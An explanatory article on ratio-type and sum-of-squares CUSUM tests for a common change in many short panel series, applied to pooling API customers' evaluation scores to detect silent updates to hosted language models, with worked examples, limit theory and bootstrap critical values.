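# Ratio-type CUSUM tests for a common change in many short series, and their use for detecting silent model updates across API customers

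## Silent model updates, evaluation panels and change-point tests

A ratio-type CUSUM test checks whether many short series of measurements all changed level at the same unknown time. CUSUM stands for cumulative sum. The test adds up the measurements' deviations from their average and tracks how far the running total drifts from zero. The ratio-type version divides the drift in one stretch of the data by the drift in another, so that the size of the random noise cancels and nobody has to know or estimate it.

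The ratio-type CUSUM test for many short series comes from insurance statistics. It might also help customers who use a language model through an API detect whether the provider has changed it without telling them. No published work appears to have tried this. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, remarking that CUSUM control charts would be worth exploring as an alternative to its own detection method.

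### What can change behind an endpoint

An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send text to a model on the provider's machines and receive an answer. The provider serves the model at a named address, called an endpoint. The customer sees only this name, the request and the answer, and must trust the provider about everything else.

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) lists the main ways an LLM API's output can change. A provider can train the model further, which replaces its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. It can quantise the weights, storing them at lower numerical precision to save money. It can edit the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before the customer's text. Rogue employees or bad updates caused three such incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok on X in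 2025. Requests can also go to the wrong servers, and new graphics processors, or a new version of the software that drives them, can alter the output while the weights stay the same.

A silent update is any such change to the model or serving system that customers are not told about. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) contrasts hosted models with ordinary software dependencies, which have version numbers and which developers test before adopting. A hosted model can change without any action by the developer using it. Silent updates also affect regulators. According to *Silent Updates* (2026), the model that a compliance document refers to may not be the one customers get.

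The differences can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a test in which Kirgis and colleagues queried ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same API model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. But the provider could point that name at newer versions, so the result is little evidence about names that providers promise to keep on one version.

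### Snapshots and aliases

A snapshot is one fixed version of a model. An alias is a name that points to a snapshot, and the provider can change which one. A date in the name used to be the usual sign of a snapshot, but it no longer is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* says its identifiers carried a date before the Claude 4.6 generation, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, while the shorter claude-sonnet-4-5 was an alias for the newest dated snapshot. From 4.6 onwards, the undated name is itself the snapshot, and a new version gets a new name. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page lists a single snapshot, gpt-6-astra, which also has no date in its name.

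Other model names are meant to refer to different models over time. OpenAI's *Chat Latest* points to the model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists new snapshots for it on 28 May, 24 June, 6 August and 7 October 2026. Google switches its "latest" aliases at each release, after two weeks' notice by email. It says only that the models behind its "stable" names "usually don't change".

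A model's behaviour can change under the same snapshot name because the systems around its weights can change. Anthropic says it will not change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic can change and occasionally produce minor differences in behaviour. On 25 September 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding bug that had degraded both models' understanding of images. OpenAI kept the same model names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

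Providers also redirect old model names to newer models. Google (2026) announced in its release notes for 8 October that requests to gemini-3.7-flash now go to gemini-3.8-flash, and requests to gemini-3.5-flash go to gemini-3.6-flash. A customer whose software still requests the old version gets a different model without an error message.

All of these changes were public, so only customers who did not read the changelogs would have missed them. The changes show that a model's behaviour can shift while its name stays the same. Unannounced changes are harder to count because outsiders have to infer them. Chauvin and colleagues logged 37 suspected ones while monitoring 189 endpoints.

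### Evaluation panels

Customers can guard against silent updates by testing the model regularly. A customer picks a fixed set of items (such as questions with known answers or coding tasks with automatic checks), runs them through the endpoint every day or week, and records the share the model passes. The resulting series of scores is an evaluation panel. Statisticians use "panel" to mean one unit's series in a collection of many.

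*GardenBench* (2026) is a small benchmark for daily use of this kind. In a trial from 20 to 28 July 2026, it showed a slight fall in the performance of GPT-5.6 Sol between 26 and 27 July. On 29 July, OpenAI announced that it had changed the model after deployment. The timing suggests a link, but the fall could have been noise, because the series covered only nine days, the fall came near the end, and other models' scores also fluctuated from day to day.

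Noise is unavoidable because a language model usually draws each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, so its answers to the same question can differ. Chauvin and colleagues explain that the probabilities themselves also vary, because a server processes many customers' requests in one batch and the other requests affect the arithmetic. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* summarises a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, who found that an unchanged version gave a different answer in 2.8% and 7.0% of cases when they asked again.

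If a model has a true pass rate of 80% on 100 equally hard items and its answers are independent, its score has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 percentage points. (The standard deviation is smaller if the model nearly always passes some items and nearly always fails the others.) In the equally hard case, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, so comparing two runs can't reliably reveal a real fall of 3 points.

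Repeated sampling makes it easier to tell real changes from sampling noise, but it costs more. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) describes a study that ran each item 50 times on commercial models for this reason. Few customers will pay for that every day. DailyBench, a public project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, according to Chauvin and colleagues.

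Pooling scores across customers takes less work, because no customer has to run extra items. Suppose that 100 customers each run their own 100 items, that all of their scores fall by 3 points, and that their noise is independent. The standard deviation of the average difference drops by a factor of √100, from 5.7 points to 0.57, so the fall is more than five standard deviations.

### A CUSUM on six numbers

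Determining whether and when the level of a series changed is a change-point problem. The classical source is a 1954 paper by the statistician E. S. Page. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) frames the monitoring of language models in the same way, with observations following one distribution up to an unknown time and another afterwards. That work concerns online monitoring, in which data keep arriving and the monitor must decide when to raise an alarm. The panel tests are retrospective and check whether the level changed somewhere within a finished block of readings.

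Here are six weekly scores, invented for the purpose, with an average of 78.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score | 80 | 83 | 80 | 75 | 76 | 74 |
| Deviation from 78 | +2 | +5 | +2 | −3 | −2 | −4 |
| Running sum (CUSUM) | 2 | 7 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 0 |

The running sum has to end at zero because deviations from an average cancel, so the useful measure is how far it gets from zero along the way. Here it reaches 9 after the third run, where the high scores stop and the low ones begin. If the same scores came in the order 80, 75, 83, 74, 80, 76, the running sum would be 2, −1, 4, 0, 2, 0, never further from zero than 4.

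Without noise, if the level shifts by δ after reading τ out of T, the running sum is furthest from zero at τ, and this peak distance is |δ| × τ(T − τ)/T. In the table, the first three scores average 81 and the last three 75, so δ is −6 and the formula gives 6 × 3 × 3/6 = 9. A shift of the same size after the first reading would have given a peak of 5.

To judge whether a peak of 9 is large, a statistician works out how the peak would behave under the null hypothesis that nothing changed. The test declares a change when the peak exceeds a threshold called the critical value. The size of the test is its false alarm rate, the probability of exceeding the critical value when nothing changed, and the usual target is 5%. Its power is the probability of exceeding the critical value when there was a change. Raising the critical value lowers both size and power.

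If nothing changed and the six scores are independent, each of their 720 possible orders is equally likely. The highest possible peak is 9, which occurs only when the three high scores or the three low scores come first. This happens in 72 orders, so a critical value of 9 gives a false-alarm rate of 10%. Since no higher peak is possible, a 5% test by this method can never declare a change from any six readings, however cleanly they divide. With eight readings, the test can declare a change at a false-alarm rate as low as about 3%, but only when all four high scores come before or after all four low ones.

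The count relied on independent readings, but scores from neighbouring days may not be independent. Autocorrelation is the correlation between a series and its own earlier values. It is positive if a score above the customer's norm tends to be followed by another. Errors of the same sign then arrive in runs, and the running sum wanders further even when the level has not changed. If each error has variance 1, the sum of two independent errors has variance 2, while the sum of two errors with a correlation of 0.3 has variance 2.6. A critical value calculated for independent errors therefore produces too many false alarms.

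### From insurers to API customers

In *Testing Structural Changes in Panel Data with Small Fixed Panel Size*, Peštová and Pešta (2015) encountered the many-series form of the problem in non-life insurance, where an association collects yearly claim totals from many companies over perhaps 10 to 15 years. The association needs to know whether claims shifted across the companies in the same year, because the standard forecasting method assumes that no such shift occurred.

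In the API setting, each customer corresponds to a company, each evaluation run to a year and each score to a claim total. Whoever collects the scores, perhaps an auditor or a group of customers, corresponds to the association. The series are also short. Google released gemini-3.7-flash on 13 August 2026 and began redirecting the name to a different model on 8 October, exactly eight weeks later, so a customer who tested it weekly would have had eight or nine readings before the change.

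Earlier tests for a common change in panel data assumed long series. Peštová and Pešta instead keep the length T fixed and let the number of panels N grow. Their model is

Y_it = μ_i + δ_i·1{t > τ} + σε_it,  for i = 1, …, N and t = 1, …, T.

Y_it is customer i's score in run t, and μ_i is that customer's normal level, so the model allows some customers' items to be harder than others'. The term 1{t > τ} equals 0 up to the change time τ and 1 afterwards, so the shift δ_i, which may differ between customers, applies only after τ. The noise ε_it has mean 0 and variance 1, and σ is an unknown scale that all the panels share. For example, a customer with μ_i = 80 and δ_i = −4, in a panel of ten runs with τ = 6, has an expected score of 80 in runs 1 to 6 and 76 in runs 7 to 10.

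The null hypothesis is τ = T, which means the change comes after the last observation and has no effect. Under the alternative, τ is earlier than T and at least one δ_i differs from zero. The model allows autocorrelation within a panel, as long as its pattern is the same in every panel, and assumes the panels are independent of one another. Peštová and Pešta consider independence reasonable for insurers, since a large association's claims are well diversified.

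API customers are in a different position because they all depend on one supplier. Whether the test can work for them depends on three conditions. First, a silent update must reach all of them at the same time, because the statistical model has a single τ and a provider that moves its customers over in stages gives them several. Second, the update must move their scores in the same direction, because the ratio test adds the scores together, so a gain of 3 points for one customer cancels a loss of 3 points for another. Third, the noise in their scores must be independent, as the drop from 5.7 points to 0.57 required. A server problem that lowers every customer's score does not average out, however many customers are pooled.

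## How the ratio statistic is built

An auditor who holds every customer's scores could average them at each run and apply an ordinary CUSUM to the averages. *Change Point in Panel Data with Small Fixed Panel Size* (Peštová and Pešta, 2016) studies essentially this test. When nothing has changed and there are many customers, the test statistic behaves like the unknown noise scale, σ, multiplied by a random quantity that does not involve σ. Noisier scores therefore give larger values, so the auditor needs an estimate of σ to set a critical value.

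σ is hard to estimate because a shift looks like noise when its timing is unknown. Here are eight invented weekly averages for a group of customers.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer average | 80.2 | 79.9 | 80.1 | 79.8 | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.2 | 78.0 |

The level drops by about 2 points after run 4. The averages have a standard deviation of about 0.16 within each half but 1.05 across all eight, so an auditor who used the larger figure would set the critical value far too high.

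In *Ratio tests for change point detection* (2008), Horváth, Horváth and Hušková describe the same difficulty for a single long series. The noise estimate has to be good whether or not the level changed, which is harder when successive readings are dependent. They solved this by dividing the CUSUM of the first part of the series by the CUSUM of the second part. The ratio statistic of Peštová and Pešta applies this idea to many short series.

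### The definition

Choose a split t, so that runs 1 to t form an early stretch and runs t + 1 to T a late one. Write Ȳ_it for customer i's average over the early stretch and Ỹ_it for the same customer's average over the late stretch. The numerator is the largest CUSUM in the early stretch:

A_t = max over s = 1, …, t of |Σ_i Σ_{r = 1…s} (Y_ir − Ȳ_it)|

The inner sum adds up one customer's deviations over the first s runs, and the outer sum adds the customers together. Only then does the formula take the absolute value and look for the s that makes it largest. The denominator does the same for the late stretch, counting back from the last run:

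B_t = max over s = t, …, T − 1 of |Σ_i Σ_{r = s+1…T} (Y_ir − Ỹ_it)|

Counting backwards makes no difference to the size of the sums, because the deviations in each stretch add up to zero. The ratio statistic is the largest quotient over all permitted splits:

R_N(T) = max over t = 2, …, T − 2 of A_t / B_t

If the level shifted at τ and the split comes a little later, the early stretch contains scores from both levels, so its CUSUM drifts far from zero. The late stretch contains only scores from the new level, so its CUSUM reflects only noise and the quotient is large. If the split comes before τ, the shift falls in the late stretch and makes the quotient small. The statistic takes the maximum over t, so the test doesn't require knowing τ in advance.

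The splits stop at 2 and T − 2 because a CUSUM needs at least two readings. A single reading equals its own average, so A_1 and B_{T−1} are always zero. A zero A_1 would be harmless, but a zero B_{T−1} would make the quotient infinite. The same problem exists in long series, where a very short late stretch has a CUSUM close to zero. Pešta (2019), in *Dynamics and Instabilities in Time Series and Panel Data*, explains that the search may begin at the start of a long series but must stop some way before the end. In his simulations for long series, the 5% critical value fell from 7.29 to 4.75 when the search left out a fifth of the series at each end instead of a tenth.

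### The noise scale cancels, and only the totals matter

If nothing changed, customer i's score in run r is μ_i + σε_ir. Subtracting the customer's average removes μ_i and leaves σ(ε_ir − ε̄_it), where ε̄_it is the average of the customer's noise terms over the stretch. Every term in A_t and B_t has the factor σ, which cancels in the division. If there was a change, the deviations also contain the shifts δ_i. Dividing the numerator and denominator by σ shows that R depends on the shifts only through δ_i/σ. For the same reason, R does not change if all customers report fractions instead of percentages.

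Because the formula adds the customers together before taking absolute values, it can be written with far fewer numbers. Let W_r = Y_1r + … + Y_Nr be the total of all customers' scores in run r. The T totals W_1, …, W_T make up the summed series, and the numerator becomes

A_t = max over s = 1, …, t of |Σ_{r = 1…s} (W_r − W̄_t)|

where W̄_t is the average of the first t totals. The denominator simplifies in the same way. A hundred customers with eight runs each have 800 scores, but R depends only on eight totals. Dividing the totals by N turns them into customer averages and leaves R unchanged, which is why the table of averages above is enough to calculate it.

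With this reduction, customers could contribute to a joint total instead of revealing their individual scores, but shifts in opposite directions cancel.

Missing scores also cause trouble, because the formula assumes that every customer has a score in every run. If 100 customers average 80 and one whose normal score is 40 skips a run, the average of the other 99 is 80.4. That jump of 0.4 has nothing to do with the model, yet it is more than twice the noise in the example.

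### The eight averages worked through

For the eight averages, the five permitted splits give these values.

| Split t | Numerator A_t | Denominator B_t | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.15 | 2.53 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 1.52 | 0.13 | 11.4 |
| 6 | 2.67 | 0.10 | 26.7 |

The largest ratio is at t = 6, so R = 26.7. At this split, the six averages in the early stretch have a mean of 79.33.

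| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deviation from 79.33 | +0.87 | +0.57 | +0.77 | +0.47 | −1.23 | −1.43 |
| Running sum | 0.87 | 1.43 | 2.20 | 2.67 | 1.43 | 0 |

(The running sums come from unrounded deviations.) The sum is furthest from zero after run 4, so the numerator is 2.67. The late stretch has only two readings, 78.2 and 78.0. Their mean is 78.1, so their deviations are +0.1 and −0.1, and the denominator is 0.1. With two readings, the denominator is always half the gap between them. The ratio is 2.67 divided by 0.1, or 26.7.

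The level dropped after run 4, but the best split is t = 6, so the best split does not estimate the change time. Applying the noiseless-peak formula to the first t runs gives a numerator of |δ| × τ(t − τ)/t for any split after τ, which grows with t. For a drop of 2 after run 4, it is 1.6 at t = 5 and 2.67 at t = 6. A later split also leaves a shorter late stretch, so the CUSUM in the denominator tends to be smaller. Peštová and Pešta use a separate estimate to date a change, and they replaced its formula in their 2016 erratum.

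The example also shows that R can depend heavily on the last two readings. If the final average had been 78.18 instead of 78.0, the denominator at t = 6 would have been 0.01 and R would have been 267. If it had been 77.4, R would have been 6.7. The evidence for a drop after run 4 is much the same in all three cases. Because a small denominator can produce a large R just as a large shift can, the critical value has to allow for this. For eight independent readings, the example's R of 26.7 is slightly below the 5% critical value.

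### The sum-of-squares version

Maciak, Peštová and Pešta (2018), in *Structural Breaks in Dependent, Heteroscedastic, and Extremal Panel Data*, define a second statistic beside R. It keeps the splits and the running sums, but squares the running sums and adds them up instead of picking out the largest:

S_N(T) = max over t = 2, …, T − 2 of [Σ_{s = 1…t} {Σ_i Σ_{r = 1…s} (Y_ir − Ȳ_it)}²] / [Σ_{s = t…T−1} {Σ_i Σ_{r = s+1…T} (Y_ir − Ỹ_it)}²]

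The noise scale cancels here as σ²/σ², and S, like R, depends only on the summed series. For the eight averages, the ratios at t = 2 to 6 are about 0.002, 0.005, 6.0, 274 and 1,681, so S = 1,681. Squaring puts S on a different scale from R, so it needs its own critical values. At t = 6, the denominator of S is still only the square of half the gap between the last two readings, so S is at least as vulnerable as R to a chance near-tie between them.

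S uses the whole path of the running sum, so the two statistics can lead to different conclusions. Maciak and colleagues applied both to ten years of claims from 157 American insurers, divided by the premiums each insurer had earned. S indicated a change, at 10,544 against a 5% critical value of 8,698, but R was 39.9, below its critical value of 52.4. They attribute the disagreement to R's lower power. The figures for R need some caution, because Peštová and Pešta had earlier reported the same two values for claims not divided by premiums. One of the two descriptions of the data is probably wrong.

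### The distribution of R when nothing changed

Peštová and Pešta derive the distribution of R under the null hypothesis for their panel model, assuming in addition that all customers' noise series share one distribution. As N grows with T fixed, R_N(T) converges in distribution to

max over t = 2, …, T − 2 of [max over s = 1, …, t of |X_s − (s/t)X_t|] / [max over s = t, …, T − 1 of |Z_s − ((T − s)/(T − t))Z_t|]

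where Z_t = X_T − X_t, and X_1, …, X_T are jointly normal with mean zero. The covariance of X_t and X_v equals the covariance between one customer's accumulated noise over the first t runs and over the first v runs. Convergence in distribution means that, for large N, the probability of R exceeding any given threshold is close to the probability that this expression exceeds it.

X_t is a running total of normal noise, and X_s − (s/t)X_t is the CUSUM of that noise within the first t runs. The limit is therefore the ratio statistic of a single series of T normal numbers with the same autocorrelation as the customers' readings. If successive readings are independent, the series can be T independent draws from a standard normal distribution.

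The auditor can therefore find the critical value by simulating many such series, calculating R for each, and taking the value that 5% of the R values exceed. Peštová and Pešta used 2,000 series in their simulations. The critical value depends on T and the autocorrelation, but not on σ or N. The auditor still has to estimate the autocorrelation or handle it in some other way.

The proof rests on the central limit theorem, by which the sum of many independent random quantities is approximately normal. It begins with the scaled running total of all customers' noise,

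U_N(t) = (1/(σ√N)) Σ_i Σ_{s = 1…t} (Y_is − μ_i).

Each customer contributes a vector of T accumulated noise terms, one for each run. These vectors are independent across customers and have the same covariances, so by the multivariate central limit theorem, (U_N(1), …, U_N(T)) converges in distribution to the jointly normal vector (X_1, …, X_T).

The difference U_N(s) − (s/t)U_N(t) equals the pooled CUSUM from the numerator of R, divided by σ√N. An analogous identity, with U_N(T) − U_N(t) in place of U_N(t), gives the denominator divided by the same σ√N. This factor cancels in the ratio, so R depends only on the T numbers U_N(1), …, U_N(T).

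That function is continuous except where a denominator is zero, which has probability zero in the limit as long as the noise in different runs is not perfectly dependent. The convergence of the U's therefore carries over to R. Peštová and Pešta refer here to the Cramér–Wold device, which reduces statements about vectors to statements about single numbers, but the step requires the continuous mapping theorem.

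The sums are approximately normal because they add scores across many customers, so T can stay small. The theory for a single long series instead relies on adding many readings over time, and an endpoint that lasts eight weeks can't supply enough of them. If the scores are already normally distributed, the result is exact for any N, even for one customer. Scores that average many test items are often close to normal, so a few dozen customers may be enough for the approximation. Adding more customers then mainly makes a shift easier to distinguish from noise.

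Customers can have different amounts of noise. Maciak and colleagues give customer i its own noise scale σ_i and prove the same limit for R and the corresponding one for S. The total noise variance Σσ_i² replaces Nσ² and cancels in the same way. They require, roughly, that every customer's share of this total shrinks toward zero as N grows. A customer who tests on five items among many who test on 500 would matter little in a large group but could dominate the noise in a small one.

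### The behaviour of R when the level shifted

A test is consistent if its power approaches 100% as the amount of data grows. Peštová and Pešta prove that the test based on R is consistent under two conditions, again with T fixed and N growing. At least three readings must follow the change (τ ≤ T − 3), and |Σδ_i|/√N must grow without limit. R then exceeds any fixed number with a probability that approaches 1. The same holds for the critical value, because it converges to a fixed number as N grows.

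The second condition compares the total shift with the total noise. When N independent customers are added together, their noise at one run has a standard deviation of σ√N. The quantity

Δ = |Σδ_i|/(σ√N)

is the standardised shift. It also equals the shift in the customer average divided by the standard deviation of that average at one run. In the worked example, the averages fell by 1.95 and had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so Δ was about 12.

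If an update lowers every customer's score by 3 points, |Σδ_i|/√N is 3√N, which is 30 for 100 customers and 300 for 10,000. If the update affects only 50 customers in both cases, the quantity falls from 15 to 1.5, because the other customers add noise but no shift. It also does not grow if gains and losses balance. It still grows if the shifts get smaller as more customers join, provided they shrink more slowly than 1/√N.

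To prove consistency, it is enough to find one split at which the ratio grows without limit, because R is at least as large as the ratio at any single split. Peštová and Pešta take t = τ + 1, so the early stretch consists of all τ readings at the old level and one at the new. For customer i, the single new reading moves the average of this stretch by δ_i/(τ + 1). Each of the τ old readings then lies δ_i/(τ + 1) away from the average, apart from noise. The running sum over the old readings, added across customers and divided by σ√N, therefore contains a shift of size

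(τ/(τ + 1)) × Δ

and a noise term that stays bounded as N grows. Since Δ grows without limit, so does the numerator.

All the readings in the late stretch come from the new level, so its CUSUM, divided by σ√N, has the same kind of limit as if nothing had changed, a random quantity that is finite and almost never zero. The ratio therefore grows without bound. The published proof for S in Maciak and colleagues uses the same argument but mistakenly extends the running sum to run τ + 1, where it is zero by construction. The argument works if the sum stops at τ.

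### Readings needed before and after the change

The theorem requires three readings after the change because the split is at τ + 1. The early stretch must include one of them so that the numerator contains both levels, and the late stretch must contain the other two because a CUSUM needs at least two readings. Stopping the worked example after runs 5, 6 and 7 shows what happens when there are fewer than three.

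| Runs so far (T) | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Runs after the drop | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| R | 0.16 | 2.0 | 10.1 | 26.7 |
| R with numerator and denominator swapped | 8.2 | 13.0 | 15.1 | 16.9 |

With one reading after the drop, every permitted split leaves the drop in the late stretch, where it enlarges the denominator. A bigger drop would bring R closer to zero. With two readings after the drop, the largest ratio is at t = 4, which separates the old level from the new one exactly. Both CUSUMs then measure only noise, so R would still be 2.0 if the drop were 20 points instead of 2. R begins to respond to the drop at the third reading, so a customer who tests weekly would have to wait three weeks after a silent update before this test could detect it, however severe the update was.

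The last row of the table comes from the swapped statistic, the largest value of B_t/A_t, which measures noise in the early stretch and tests for the shift in the late one. Its consistency theorem requires at least three readings before the change (τ ≥ 3) but only one after it. This makes it better suited to detecting recent silent updates, since customers often have several readings at the old level and want to know whether the latest ones differ. But a single reading can't distinguish a lasting drop from one bad run.

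Pešta notes that the swapped statistic for a long series has different critical values. That is true if the two versions search different ranges of splits, for instance because each goes up to the end where its own denominator is safe. In the panel version, t runs from 2 to T − 2 in both cases, and the swapped statistic is R calculated on the readings in reverse order. The normal series in the limit theorem has the same distribution forwards and backwards, so both versions have the same critical value when N is large. An auditor who calculates both and keeps the larger needs a higher critical value, because noise in either statistic can then produce a false alarm.

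A related statistic, which Pešta describes for single series, avoids choosing a direction. It divides the CUSUM of the whole series at run t by the sum of the early and late CUSUMs. At the right split, the numerator contains the full shift and the denominator contains only noise from the two sides. For the eight averages, the largest value is 3.9/(0.2 + 0.1) = 13, at t = 4, where the drop occurred. *Changepoint in dependent and non-stationary panels* (2020) tests very short panels for a common change using self-normalised statistics, which are scaled by a quantity from the same data.

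## What self-normalisation removes and what it leaves

The ratio statistic R is one of a family of self-normalised statistics of the form G/V, where G measures the evidence for a change and V is a normalising factor calculated from the same data. If nothing has changed, G behaves like σ times a random quantity g, and V behaves like σ times another random quantity v, so G/V behaves like g/v, which does not involve σ.

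V remains random however much data there is, unlike a usual estimate of σ, which gets closer to σ as data accumulate. The critical value allows for this randomness because it comes from the distribution of g/v.

Hong, Linton and colleagues (2024), in *Kolmogorov–Smirnov type testing for structural breaks*, trace self-normalisation to Student's t statistic of 1908, which divides an average by a standard deviation calculated from the same few readings. In the smallest possible case, with four runs, the only permitted split is t = 2, and R = |W_1 − W_2| / |W_3 − W_4|, where W_r is the total of all customers' scores in run r. For independent normal readings, R has the distribution of the absolute value of a t statistic with one degree of freedom, so the 5% critical value is 12.7. It is this high because σ is unknown; an auditor who knew σ could divide the first gap by its true standard deviation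 and use a critical value of 1.96.

### Normalisers for a single series

According to Hong and colleagues, Kiefer and co-authors (2000) and Lobato (2001) developed self-normalisation for time series, and Shao (2010) generalised it. Shao's V is, up to a constant, the root mean square of the series' running sum.

Shao and Zhang pointed out in the same year that this V does not work for detecting changes, because a shift enlarges V along with G. When the shift is very large, the noise hardly matters, and the running sum rises in a straight line to its peak and then falls in another back to zero. The peak of this triangle is always √3 (about 1.73) times its root mean square. The 5% critical value that Hong and colleagues simulated for this statistic is 3.06, so the test would always miss a large enough shift.

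To fix this, Shao and Zhang calculated V separately before and after each candidate change time. At the true change time, neither part contains the shift. Ratio tests also separate the two parts, but put one in the numerator and the other in the denominator. Pešta and Wendler (2018), in *Nuisance Parameters Free Changepoint Detection in Non-stationary Series*, trace ratio tests to a 2000 paper by Kim on changes in persistence, meaning how long the effects of a disturbance last. *Ratio tests for change point detection* and Madurkayová's *Ratio type statistics for detection of changes in mean* (2011) applied these tests to changes in the mean.

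### Variance, correlation and other unknowns

A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the distribution of a test statistic but is of no interest in itself. Examples are the noise variance and the correlation between a customer's successive readings. A test that does not depend on the variance can still depend on the correlation, and a test that depends on neither can still be affected by something else, such as a noise level that changes over time.

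In a long series, self-normalisation removes both the variance and the correlation. The variance of a sum of many successive errors is close to the number of errors times a constant, the long-run variance, which combines the variance with all the autocorrelations. The correlation matters only through this constant, which cancels just as σ does.

A short series has no such constant. Suppose errors have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring runs, 0.09 two runs apart, 0.027 three runs apart and so on. The variance of their sum, divided by the number of errors, is 1.30 for two errors, 1.61 for five and 1.73 for ten, and slowly approaches its limit of 1.86. The early and late stretches of a short panel usually differ in length, so correlation affects them differently and its effects do not cancel.

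Suppose there are ten runs with a split at t = 8. With this correlation, the standard deviation of the running sum halfway through the early stretch is 18% larger than with independent errors. The denominator is half the gap between the last two readings, and its standard deviation is 16% smaller because neighbouring errors are more alike. The ratio is therefore typically about 40% larger even though nothing has changed, so critical values for independent readings would be too low.

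With T fixed, self-normalisation therefore removes only the ratio test's dependence on the variance, and only if the noise level is steady across runs. If every customer's noise were twice as large in the early runs as in the late ones, the numerator would tend to double relative to the denominator.

### Estimating the correlation

One way to handle the correlation is to estimate it and simulate the limiting distribution with the estimate. Ten readings from one customer are too few to estimate autocorrelation well, but pooling the readings from hundreds of customers gives a much better estimate, provided that the customers share the same pattern of autocorrelation.

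The auditor must first remove any shift. Otherwise, readings on the same side of the change deviate in the same direction, which looks like positive correlation. This requires an estimate of the change time, and Peštová and Pešta choose the t between 2 and T that minimises

D(t) = (1/w(t)) Σ_i Σ_{s = 1…t} (Y_is − Ȳ_it)²,

where w(t) is a weight, equal to t² in their simulations. An estimate of T means no change. The auditor then subtracts each customer's average before the estimated change from the earlier readings, and the average after it from the later ones. What remains are the residuals.

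The auditor estimates the correlation between neighbouring runs by multiplying each residual by the next one, adding the products across runs and customers, and scaling the total by the estimated variance. The auditor does the same for longer gaps. Peštová and Pešta then multiply the estimates by a kernel, a set of weights that shrink as the gap between runs grows. With the window width they report, the weight for neighbouring runs is one quarter, although they found that wider windows gave comparable results. They use the weighted estimates to build the covariance matrix of the limit and simulate the critical value.

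Subtracting averages biases the correlation estimates. For ten independent readings with no change, the residuals of any two readings have a correlation of −1/9, and adding customers does not remove this bias. R depends only on differences between readings within a stretch, so adding the same correlation to every pair does not affect it. The version by Maciak and colleagues, which uses no kernel, therefore gives the right limit in this case.

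With autocorrelated errors, the false-alarm rates are a little too high. When the correlation between neighbouring runs was 0.3, the simulations of Peštová and Pešta gave rates of 6.2% to 7.2% instead of 5%. The kernel cannot be the whole reason, because Maciak and colleagues did not use a kernel and still got rates between 6% and 7% in most comparable settings.

### Resampling whole customers

The bootstrap avoids estimating the correlation. It draws from the observed data with replacement to create artificial data sets, then uses them to estimate how R varies when nothing has changed. Peštová and Pešta draw a customer's whole row of T residuals at a time, instead of single readings, because the row already contains the correlation over time.

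1. Estimate the change time by minimising D(t).
2. Calculate the residuals, which gives one row of T numbers per customer.
3. Draw N rows at random with replacement, so that some customers appear several times and others not at all.
4. From every drawn residual, subtract the average of all customers' original residuals for the same run, and calculate R from the result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times (2,000 in the simulations) and take the value that 5% of the R values exceed as the critical value.

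With many customers and no change, the bootstrap critical value provably agrees with the one from the limiting distribution. The proof requires a change-time estimate that is correct with probability approaching 1. In the simulations, the false-alarm rate was between 3.2% and 4.1%, so the bootstrap test was slightly conservative.

The bootstrap's power was often no better than its false-alarm rate. In the corrected version of the paper, its power was 10% or less in 45 of the 72 settings with a change near the middle of the series. When a third of 200 customers shifted in a panel of ten runs with independent normal noise, the bootstrap detected the change in 5% of cases and the simulated limit in 45%. The bootstrap did better than the simulated limit in only six of the 72 settings. Yet the text of that version still includes the claim that the bootstrap "outperforms the classical asymptotics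 in all scenarios".

The change-time estimate probably explains much of this. For independent noise and w(t) = t², the expected value of D(t) per customer is σ²(t − 1)/t² up to the change. After the change it gains the term m × τ(t − τ)/t³, where m is the average of δ_i², the squared shift, over all customers. The noise term falls as t grows, which favours "no change" unless the shift term outweighs it.

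With ten runs and a change after the fifth, the expected value is 0.16σ² at t = 5 and 0.09σ² + 0.025m at t = 10. The estimate can find the change reliably only if m exceeds 2.8σ². For σ = 0.1 this threshold is 0.028, and Peštová and Pešta give 0.029. The shifts in their simulations lay between 1 and 3, and the squared shifts averaged 4.3 among the customers that shifted. If σ was 1, the same calculation gives the following thresholds for 200 customers with independent normal noise.

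| Runs | Change after run | Customers that shift | Average squared shift m | Threshold for m | Bootstrap power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 1.4 | 2.8 | 5% |
| 10 | 5 | 66% | 2.9 | 2.8 | 59% |
| 10 | 5 | 100% | 4.3 | 2.8 | 100% |
| 25 | 12 | 66% | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6% |
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 4.3 | 3.8 | 97% |
| 10 | 3 | 100% | 4.3 | 6.3 | 5% |
| 25 | 5 | 100% | 4.3 | 19 | 5% |

Power drops sharply wherever m is below the threshold. This is an inference from the assumptions behind the estimate, and Peštová and Pešta do not discuss it. A plausible reason is that a missed change leaves the shift in the residuals, so the artificial data sets also produce large values of R, which raise the critical value.

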